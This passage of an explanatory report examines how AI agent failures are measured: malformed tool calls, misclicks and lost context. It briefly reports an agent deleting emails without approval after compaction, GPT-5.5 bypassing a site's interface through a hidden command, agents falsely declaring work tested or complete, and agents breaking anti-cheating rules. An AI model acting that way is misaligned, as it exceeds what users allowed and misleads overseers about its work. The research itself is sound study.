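Ronacher's explanation could be tested by continuing the same failing sessions with Opus 4.8 but giving it a flat edit tool like Claude Code's. If the explanation is right, most of the invented fields should disappear. If they persist, long quoted strings or the session's history would be more likely causes than the tool's unfamiliar shape.

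### What happened next

Willison asked whether independent harnesses should include several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model. That would reduce errors, but two models in the same harness would then use different tools.

Two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team discussed their edit tool in an interview recorded that month, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). One of them, Cat Wu, said the team keeps the tool mainly so that the interface can show users each change and ask for approval, and thought they could probably remove it. The interview doesn't cover the invented fields.

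Version 0.84.2 of the Pi harness added strict mode as an experimental option for its reading, editing, writing and command-line tools. The same release stopped Pi from rejecting calls where a model sends one edit without wrapping it in a list. Pi now treats the edit as a list of one. These changes would reduce the number of rejected edits even without a new Claude model. However, Anthropic limits how complex a strict tool definition can be, and Ronacher presumes that this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

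It is less clear whether stronger models have the same fault. Ronacher left Claude Fable out of the tests, suspecting that Anthropic's safety filters might redirect some requests to Opus without notice.

Claude Code users have also reported unreadable calls, including on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than those in Ronacher's report. *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* (yurukusa, May 2026) sorts five such reports into four patterns and attributes two of the patterns to the model and one to the harness's parser. One report had drawn over 60 reactions by early June, according to yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026). In ACE Blog's *Fixing "The model's tool call could not be parsed" in Claude Code*, one user's diagnosis is that the model had spent its whole output allowance on thinking, so the call never appeared. Strict mode couldn't prevent that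 failure, since it can't complete a call once the model reaches its output limit.

Reports like these can't give a failure rate, and a popular product collects more complaints than an obscure one.

### One model at many hosts

So far, the harness has been the main suspected source of errors. Another possible source is the service that runs the model, which sits between the harness and the model. Researchers can measure its effect with open-weight models. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company can run the same model.

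The *K2 Vendor Verifier*, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, tests how well other companies run Moonshot's Kimi K2 models. It sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and calculates schema accuracy, the share of attempted tool calls that match the schema. The table gives some results from 15 November 2025, in per cent. vLLM and SGLang are free programs for running models, and the others are companies.

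| Host or program | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fireworks | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepInfra | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| vLLM | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| SGLang | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4 | 95.7 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

Each column is one model, yet the malformed rate ranges from zero to 28% in the first and from zero to 15% in the second. K2 Thinking is the newer of the two. Someone who tested both at Together would conclude that malformed calls had fallen by almost half. At DeepInfra they would seem to have risen from nothing to 13%, and at Moonshot there would be no change at all. (Moonshot's settings also made the newer model's output more random, so the columns differ in more than the model.)

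An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains much of the variation for K2 0905. On the first attempt, the model made only 248 tool calls through vLLM, and 218 were valid. Moonshot's own service had produced almost 1,300, all valid. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
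- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data structure, and the template that builds the prompt then inserted that structure as stray text.
- vLLM's parser discarded otherwise valid calls when their identifiers departed slightly from the official format. The model had sometimes copied the wrong format from earlier messages.

After Moonshot corrected the prompt template, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. The number of valid calls more than quadrupled, but the share of calls that were malformed doubled, from 12% to 24%. Before the correction, the model rarely made a tool call, so it had few chances to make a malformed one.

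Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, through a component called the Enforcer, so its perfect score doesn't measure how often the model alone gets a call wrong. The 24% is probably closer to that rate. Several other hosts score between 72% and 76% accuracy, about what one would expect from the same model without the constraint.

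A perfect schema score doesn't rule out other tool-calling errors. All of Groq's K2 0905 calls matched the schema, but Moonshot found that the model on Groq often differed from the official service in when it called a tool. In a forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq's staff explained that they had improved their parser's detection of failed tool calls and now returned those as request errors. If a test leaves such requests out of its total, they don't lower schema accuracy, however many there are. It is unclear whether this happened in Moonshot's test.

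Closed models can vary by host as well. The user dmitry_afk (2026), in *Deterministic editToolCall JSON parse failure on cursor-agent*, compared six sessions of Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding agent Cursor. Every edit failed in the sessions Cursor routed through Amazon's Bedrock, always with a comma missing at the same position, while every edit parsed in those routed through Google's Vertex. Six sessions from one company's setup are weak evidence, and the user hadn't kept the request records that Cursor's staff asked for. Still, an identical error that occurs in every session on only one route looks more like a software fault than a mistake by the model.

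Moonshot published a broader set of tests when it released Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company reports that differences between hosts are widespread and warns that users may be unable to tell a weak model from a badly run one.

### A comparison that isolates the model

To isolate the model's contribution, a researcher would run the older and newer models in the same harness, with the same tools, schemas, service and sampling settings, and with strict mode off. The harness would log every call before applying any alias, filter or retry, and the researcher would count only first attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared two models that ran in different harnesses, so that comparison doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

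The test should include long sessions as well as fresh requests, since Ronacher's failures never appeared in fresh requests. Recorded sessions are convenient for this, but a model may copy errors from the session it is given, as Kimi K2 did with badly formed identifiers in its history. It would be safer to record sessions from both models and have each continue the other's as well as its own. It would also help to use at least two edit tools, one similar to the tool the models were probably trained on and one unfamiliar. A model that does well only with the familiar tool has learned a particular format, not the broader skill of following a schema.

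Some means of separating the model's errors from those of the surrounding software already exist. Since April 2026, Claude Code has had an option to log complete API requests and responses. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates failures of its own serving software, such as raw tool-call markup leaking into an answer, from failures that it attributes to the model or the engine running it. With a closed model, though, logs don't show any constraint or repair applied inside the provider's service. The fall from 2.8% to 0.7% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on MCP-Bench, with tasks and tools held constant, is therefore good evidence of a better model only if OpenAI's service handled both models' calls the same way.

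Running the whole comparison again with strict mode on would measure the software's share, as OpenAI's 2024 test did for GPT-4o.

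## Measuring misclicks in agents that use a screen

Some agents use a screen made for people, reading screenshots and responding with clicks, taps and typing. A click is little more than a pair of coordinates, so a program that only checks whether each call fits the schema will miss clicks that land in the wrong place.

### From an intention to a pair of numbers

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone. At each step, the harness captures the screen at 1,206 by 2,622 pixels and shrinks the image to 706 by 1,536 to stay within the size limit of Anthropic's service. The model chooses what to tap based on the smaller image and outputs a position. The harness converts that position to a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction and taps there.

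Suppose the centre of a Save button is 353 pixels across and 384 down in the small picture. That point is 500 across and 250 down on the common scale, and 603 pixels across and about 656 down in the original capture. An error of one pixel in the small picture becomes 1.7 pixels in the original.

A misclick is a slip in which the agent correctly picks out a target, such as the Save button, but gives coordinates that fall outside it. If the agent aims at the Share button instead, it has chosen the wrong target, perhaps because it misread an icon or misunderstood what the button does, and the tap may land exactly where the agent intended. The agent can also choose the right button and the right coordinates, but the button moves before the tap arrives.

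All three appear in the log as valid taps. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which target the agent was trying to tap, what the screenshot showed, and what was on the screen when the tap landed.

A harness can let the model click on something without giving its coordinates. It can supply an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons and fields on the screen by name, and let the model choose one by its identifier. Or it can draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model choose a number. Either method prevents misclicks on the listed elements, but the model can still choose the wrong element.

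### Bad clicks in 2024

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop with a browser, office programs and other software. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 5.3% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also had the accessibility tree. Computer science students completed 72.4%.

A study of 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, making this the most common error. The agents had often written a correct and detailed plan in their code comments before clicking in the wrong place, which is good evidence that these were slips. After one bad click, some agents kept adjusting and missing until they had used up their 15 steps. Others accidentally opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and couldn't get back to the task.

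Bad clicks appeared in 75% of the failed runs, but they may have caused a smaller share of the failures. An agent could misclick and also not know which menu changes a picture's brightness, another problem Xie and colleagues observed. The sample also mixed several ways of showing the screen to the model, so the figure doesn't describe screenshots alone.

It is still possible to estimate roughly what share of runs both failed and contained a bad click. GPT-4V failed about 88% to 95% of its runs, depending on the setting, so if the sample was typical, that share was at least two thirds. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so its share was at most 16.5%, even if every failed run contained a bad click.

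That is a drop of about three quarters or more, but better aim may not explain all of it. The tasks had changed. Leading agents also now take about 30 steps on the original benchmark, twice the old limit, which gives them more chances to recover from a miss.

### A test of pointing alone

Single-click benchmarks measure clicking accuracy separately from planning and recovery. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 instructions, each paired with its own screenshot, from 23 professional and office applications and three operating systems. Experienced users of the software drew a box around each correct target. A model is correct if the point it chooses falls inside the box.

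The targets cover an average of 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in an earlier benchmark, ScreenSpot. A square target covering 0.07% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen would be about 38 pixels wide.

*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports more recent scores on the same benchmark for a method that narrows its search for the target in stages. The table compares models that locate the target after viewing the screen once with systems that view part of it again. "7B" means about seven billion parameters.

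| Model | How it finds the target | Hits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One look | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One look | 1.6% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | One look | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Second look around its first guess | 40.2% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Search guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One look | 26.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
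| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further trained | Narrowing in stages | 38.7% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, further trained | Narrowing in stages | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |

The two Qwen models without specialised training on screens give the clearest comparison between generations. They are about the same size, and the newer one scored 26.8%, compared with 1.6% for the older one. Different teams tested them, though, so some of the gain could come from differences in the prompts or in how each team interpreted the models' coordinates.

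Changing the search method had an effect of similar size. OS-Atlas-7B, a model trained to locate things on screens, more than doubled its score when it was run again on an image cropped around its first guess. GPT-4o could hardly locate targets itself but was good at suggesting where to look, and with its suggestions OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1%.

A small model scored the 52.8% in October 2025. The leading models of late 2026 can do at least as well and may score far higher.

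The score also doesn't separate misclicks from choosing the wrong target. When asked to find the control for deleting a file or folder, OS-Atlas-7B picked the file tab of a code editor in the background, even with a second look. This error counts the same as a point one pixel outside the right button. Many of the misses on icons may also be failures to recognise the icon. OS-Atlas-7B hit 28.1% of targets with text but only 4.0% of icons without any, and Li and colleagues note that specialised icons rarely appear in the web data that models learn from.

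### Longer tasks and a moving pop-up

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD 2.0*, replaced the short tasks of the original benchmark with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, the best result. The authors conclude that agents no longer fail mainly because they can't operate an interface or write code. After reading runs from all the models they tested, they describe five recurring kinds of failure:

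- Agents miss information. In a purchasing task, a manager changes the budget and the approved supplier while the agent is working, and the agent carries on under the old rules.
- Agents act too late on a screen that keeps changing.
- Agents lack specialist knowledge. One built a metal bracket in design software that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions.
- Agents don't check their work, or notice a problem and submit anyway.
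- Agents lose track of details over a long task.

This list includes no counts, so it doesn't show which kind is most common. It also doesn't mean that execution errors have disappeared, because an agent that clicks accurately can still have lapses, such as dropping an instruction or forgetting a figure it read earlier.

The second kind of failure is the closest to a misclick. In one task, a user asks the agent to open the booking page for the hotel Le Meurice on a mock travel site and select the Deluxe Suite, but a promotional pop-up that keeps moving around the screen gets in the way. In one screenshot the pop-up is at the upper right, so the agent locates its Close button and clicks there. In the next screenshot the pop-up is still open, but at the lower left. The agent tries again, and the pop-up moves to the middle right. The agent chooses the right target each time, but its coordinates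 are out of date by the time it clicks.

Yuan and colleagues call this a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots, and argue that more reasoning cannot overcome it. Yet their records show that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, GPT-5.5 also completed the task, by finding a hidden command in the website's code that opens the checkout and calling it directly. A pass rate counts that run as a success and doesn't show the trouble. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that changes in this way, so they have little effect on the overall score.

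The same study also suggests that agents still have trouble with what they see. GPT-5.5 labelled reports of 108 runs by each of four models, including itself, and people checked the labels. It found a "GUI/visual grounding issue" in 20.4% of its own runs, 46.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 52.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 61.1% of MiniMax M3's. This label covers misread screens and wrong targets as well as bad coordinates, and a run can have one of these problems without failing because of it.

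GPT-5.5's low figure may partly reflect how seldom it clicked. It made substantial use of the visible interface in only 29 runs, compared with 87 for Opus 4.7, and usually worked through code or files. 22 of GPT-5.5's runs and 50 of Opus 4.7's were labeled as having visual problems. The totals don't show how many of these runs also involved substantial use of the interface, but if most did, GPT-5.5 had visual problems in a larger share of such runs than Opus 4.7.

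### Looking for misses and loops in the log

Checking every click by hand takes a long time, so Jang and colleagues instead searched the logs for taps followed, on the next step, by another tap within 60 pixels, which might indicate that the agent misclicked and tried again. They applied this rule to 133 runs per model in which the agents had only screenshots.

| Model | Taps | Taps followed by a nearby tap |
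|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,102 | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,236 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,384 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3,792 | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,753 | 5.3% |

The rule can count a misclick when an agent correctly presses a plus button twice to order two meals, and it can fail to count one when an agent opens the wrong page and then taps Back in a far corner. The test also includes no older models, so it can't show whether misclicks have become less common.

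When agents tapped elements by identifier, the miss rate fell to about zero. The paper takes this as evidence that agents have difficulty with seeing and pointing rather than reasoning. But it defines the rate in terms of taps by coordinates, so a tap by identifier might not count as a miss whatever its result.

Opus 4.6 passed 51.9% of the tasks when it had the accessibility tree and its extra commands, compared with 26.3% with screenshots alone. More accurate clicking explains only part of that gain. In about 70% of the 26 tasks where the extra access clearly turned failure into success, the screenshot-only run had gone wrong on the home screen or while switching apps. One of the extra commands opens an app directly, which avoids that problem.

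Loops are even harder to count. With the accessibility tree, the five leading models failed 422 runs, and in 51% of these the agent used all 50 of its steps. Some of those agents may have been stuck, while others were still making progress. In one run, Opus 4.6 searched a ride app, a mailbox and a bank account for a user's commuting costs, then ran out of steps before it finished filling in the spreadsheet. In a screenshot-only run, the same model reached the checkout of a food order and spent the rest of its steps trying to switch on a small payment control, and only this second run looks like an execution problem.

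Jang and colleagues considered an automatic rule that flags three or more nearly identical actions in a row. They decided against using it to divide up the leading models' failures because it also flagged harmless repeated scrolling and taps that happened to fall close together. Separating loops from continued effort would have required people to review the runs. The misclick measure counts taps that fall close together, so the same false alarms could inflate its rates.

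The rule did work for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a smaller open model, because its loops were obvious. When asked to set an alarm for 6:45, it made the same swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row and never saved the alarm. The rule flagged loops in 60 of the model's 119 failed runs. There is no comparable figure for the leading models, so the study can't show whether they get stuck less often.

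## Measuring lost context in long runs

An agent can also fail when all its clicks hit their targets and all its calls are correctly formatted, because it no longer acts on something it learned earlier. People call this "lost context", but the phrase covers four different faults. Newer software has almost eliminated one of them, so old and new counts are hard to compare.

### Four faults with one name

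Take the earlier example of an agent that never runs the tests its user requested at the start. The table gives four possible causes.

| Fault | What happened | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | The conversation outgrew the context window | The run stops with a length error |
| Truncation | The harness removed old messages to save space | The saved conversation may contain the request, but the prompt sent to the model doesn't |
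| Compaction loss | The harness replaced old messages with a summary that left out the request | The request is missing from the summary and from every later prompt |
| Unused information | The model had the request in front of it and didn't act on it | The request is in the last prompt |

To tell the last three apart, a researcher needs the exact prompt the model received when it went wrong. The saved conversation isn't enough, because a harness can store the full history but send the model a shortened version.

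*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a clear case of compaction loss. An agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told, "Don't act until I tell you to." At first it complied. The compaction summary then left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Failures to use available information are harder to spot. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. In the transcripts, agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops more often than they failed to look up a fact.

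Repeated calls and loops are only indirect evidence of lost context, since agents also repeat themselves for other reasons. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more directly, using an agent built on the model MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. At 590 points where the harness had compacted the history, they restored the apps to the same state and compared how the agent continued with the recent history in full and with the summary. With the summary, the agent made on average about 0.11 more blocked or failed actions on its first step. From the second step on, it also repeated more of its earlier calls.

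The agent could look up anything in AppWorld again, so these errors can occur without a permanent loss of facts. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it less clear to the agent what it has already done. Dropping the oldest messages worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, at three of the limits they tested. Summaries worked better only under the tightest limit, where the agent passed 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% without.

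### Why overflow counts say so little

In AgentBench (2023), context overflow never accounted for more than 3.5% of runs in any environment, partly because the harness trimmed the message history before each turn. It kept the task description and as many recent messages as would fit in about 3,500 tokens, then added a note with the number of messages omitted. An agent that lost an early clue this way would probably have run out of turns or given a wrong answer, and neither outcome counts as lost context.

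Liu and colleagues report that only two of their 27 models overflowed. Both had windows of 2,048 tokens, smaller than the harness's allowance, which made overflow possible. If the 3.5% gives every model equal weight, those two overflowed in nearly half of their runs in that environment.

Today's harnesses rarely let the context window overflow. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction is now routine in long runs and that harnesses trigger it well before the window is full. A count of overflows would therefore be close to zero even if every compaction summary left out something important.

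The tasks have also grown. AgentBench problems were expected to take between 5 and 50 turns. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks on which a single run averages several hundred thousand tokens, roughly a hundred times the most AgentBench's harness would pass to the model. A newer agent could therefore lose far less context per thousand tokens than an older one and still lose some in more of its runs.

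The harness also affects what survives summarisation. *AutoCompact* (2026) uses one that keeps the original task word for word and summarises only the work since then. Salle and colleagues used a harness in which the summary also replaces the task description, so a rule in that description survives only if the model copies it into the summary. The same model could therefore appear to forget more rules in the second harness than in the first.

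### Half the failures of a small model

Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, attribute almost half of one agent's failures to compaction. They trained the agent, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B called Meta-Task-32B, on command-line tasks generated with the Meta-Task method. In three runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, it passed 31.8% of the time.

They then read the failed runs, set aside those that ended in infrastructure errors or timeouts, and sorted the other 146 by cause.

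| Cause | Share of failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction loss | 47.3% | 69 |
| Flawed self-checking | 32.9% | 48 |
| Ran out of steps without settling on a solution | 15.1% | 22 |
| Repeated the same failing approach | 4.8% | 7 |

In one run, the agent had to design DNA primers, short strands written only with the letters A, C, G and T. After 221 steps and 11 compactions, it submitted a primer containing three Ns, which stand for "any base". Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had lost the four-letter rule. They don't show the compaction summaries, though, so the rule may still have been in them and the agent may have failed to apply it.

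Flawed self-checking is mostly a mistake of judgement. One agent wrote a filter to remove malicious code from web pages, tried it on five attacks it chose itself and declared it thoroughly tested. The real test suite had more than 400. In 80.1% of the failures, the agent marked the task as complete when its solution was wrong.

Success fell from 54% in runs with no compaction to 31% in runs with one or two compactions, and to 14% in runs with six or more. Compaction may not explain the drop, because harder tasks take more steps and would therefore produce more compactions and more failures even if every summary were perfect. The failure labels also overlap. An agent that spent 1,000 steps trying to write a file valid in two programming languages went through 32 compactions, and Pan and colleagues classified the failure as running out of steps.

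The 47.3% applies to Meta-Task-32B, a small model that could take in at most 37,888 tokens at a time, about a twenty-sixth of a million-token window, and that ran with its thinking mode off. Half of its training examples were no longer than 16 turns, so it may have had little training on long runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 62.9% and 64.7% on the same benchmark with the same harness, but Pan and colleagues don't break down the failures of those models or of the original Qwen3-32B, so the analysis can't show a trend.

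### A running total

In real tasks, forgetting is hard to separate from bad planning and missing knowledge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a task that requires neither planning nor knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model looks up the number for a given word and adds it to a running total, which almost any model can do once.

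The main measure, turn accuracy, checks only the latest addition. Suppose the model's running total is 45 when it should be 40, and the next word is worth 7. An answer of 52 counts as correct for that turn. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors, not just carrying old ones forward.

It did fall. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record by turn 15. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Small gains at this level matter a great deal. If accuracy were constant at p, the number of steps a model could complete with a 50% chance of no error would be

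ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues considered whether accuracy declined because the conversation grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a flawless history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect, so size largely solved this problem over 100 turns. But adding errors to the history made even the large models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

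Removing older turns from the context can therefore help. A model shown only its most recent turns stayed accurate for longer. This works here because the model needs only the latest total, but it would be a poor way to preserve an earlier request for tests.

The result changed when the Qwen3 models ran with thinking switched on, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They were then about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result more than consistency with earlier text.

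Reasoning also let models do much more in one go. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six without writing out its working. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were the leading models of 2025, and their successors may do better. The test is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake.

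### Is every step equally risky?

The formula for errors per run assumes that every step carries the same risk, which conflicts with the decline in turn accuracy. The best-known argument for a constant risk comes from more realistic tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examines METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, each with an estimate of how long it takes a person.

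Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

(1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

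According to the formula, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.322 times h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, so this length should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant failure rate would suggest that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from a failure.

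One objection is that the number of agent steps corresponding to a minute of human work varies. Long tasks are also often less clearly defined than short ones, call for rarer expertise, and require an agent to budget its time and abandon approaches that aren't working. An agent could therefore fail more often on long tasks without losing any context or making more errors per step.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a more flexible curve,

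exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s stretches the curve and k sets its shape. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model came out below 1, most of them around 0.6, and humans at 0.37. The value of k hardly changed between generations. Newer models improved because their risk was lower throughout.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk of failure is constant within every task, so the curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The agent completes about 63% of ten-minute tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that would imply 39% for twenty-minute tasks, but the agent completes 47%, because most of the successes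 at that length come from the easy half.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a fitted value below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, the risk was constant and the fitted k was 0.532, lower than Ord's typical value for agents. Zhao also cites direct evidence that METR's tasks vary in this way. In one analysis, repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

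Zhao then tested two open reasoning models on tasks where a program could check every step. In all four experiments, the models did the same opening steps less accurately when the whole task was twice as long. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens for the first model. Part of the difficulty of a long task can therefore be present from the first step, before the agent has lost any context.

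Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models withstood mistakes in their own history, whereas the models Zhao tested were sensitive to the length of the job. These findings are compatible because a model can have one weakness without the other.

### Smaller losses on longer tasks

Agents probably lose less context than they used to on tasks of a given length, but they now take on tasks long enough for the problem to return. No study has given models from 2023 and 2026 the same long task in the same harness, so this conclusion rests on partial comparisons. The most useful comes from Salle and colleagues, who ran several recent models in one harness and varied the point at which it compacted the history from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

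On PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when the harness waited until at least 260,000 tokens to compact. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about the same regardless of when compaction happened. GPT-5.4 showed no decline after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model in the study, began to decline after about eight. The newer models may write better summaries, or their training for million-token windows may have included more practice at resuming work from a summary. The sample was small, with three papers and two runs per setting.

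These scores miss much of what the summaries leave out. On ProgramBench, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly included keeping constraints. Salle and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check which rules each summary still contained.

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary, out of three |
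|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary of a run to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Some of the rise may be due to differences in which runs are averaged, since only runs with many compactions reach a thirtieth summary, and the models differ in how often they compact.

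An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost once a summary omits it. In 44 real Claude Code coding sessions, summaries omitted 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of these losses.

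However, a missing rule doesn't prove that forgetting caused a violation. Some agents in the ProgramBench runs began breaking the rules against cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context.

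## Comparing the failures of an older and a newer model

To find out how often malformed calls, misclicks and lost context each cause a run to fail, researchers read whole failed runs and decide what went wrong in each. Separate counts of these errors don't show this. Comparing the results for an older and a newer model shows which causes of failure have become less common and which have replaced them.

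### GPT-4 and o1

In March 2025, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues compared random samples of failed runs by two agents. They read 31 runs by an agent using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released about a year later, and assigned each failure a single cause.

| Cause of failure | What the agent did | GPT-4 | o1 |
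|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made an unworkable plan, or picked tools that couldn't carry it out | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | Went wrong at a crucial step | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Premature abandonment | Stopped midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing something that made no progress | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
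| Other | | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

No row measures execution errors directly. The row for repeating failed actions comes closest, but a typical loop involves both a slip, such as a badly written command, and a failure of judgement in not trying something else. The row therefore shows how often agents got stuck on their errors rather than how often they made them.

The transcripts suggest that newer models recover from execution errors better and make fewer of them. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and never repaired the damage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, then produced indentation errors and duplicate methods, but it eventually rewrote the whole file and got past the problem. In other examples, GPT-3 couldn't follow the required format for a tool call even after a reminder, and GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script with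 a separate command for every line, while o1-preview edited files without trouble.

With about 30 runs per model, chance could account for some of the differences in the table. Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval for the difference between two shares, starting from an interval for each. GPT-4's share of repeated actions is 38.7%, with an interval from 23.7% to 56.2%, and o1's is 6.3%, with an interval from 1.7% to 20.1%. The drop is 32.5 points. Its lower limit allows for GPT-4's true share being up to 15.0 points lower than measured and o1's up to 13.9 points higher:

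32.5 − √(15.0² + 13.9²) ≈ 12

The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of about 50, so the drop is probably real but could be anywhere from modest to very large. The 24-point rise in premature abandonment is much less certain. Its interval runs from 0.3 to 44.6 points, and comparing several causes makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance.

These are shares of failures, but they can be roughly converted into rates per run using the paper's success rates. GPT-4 failed about 70% of its runs on HCAST, a set of 97 software tasks that makes up most of the harder part of METR's collection. If the sampled failures are typical of those tasks, repetition ended about 27% of GPT-4's runs. Since o1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, repetition ended at most 6.3% of 70%, or about 4%, of its runs. The rate per run therefore fell at least as steeply as the share of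 failures.

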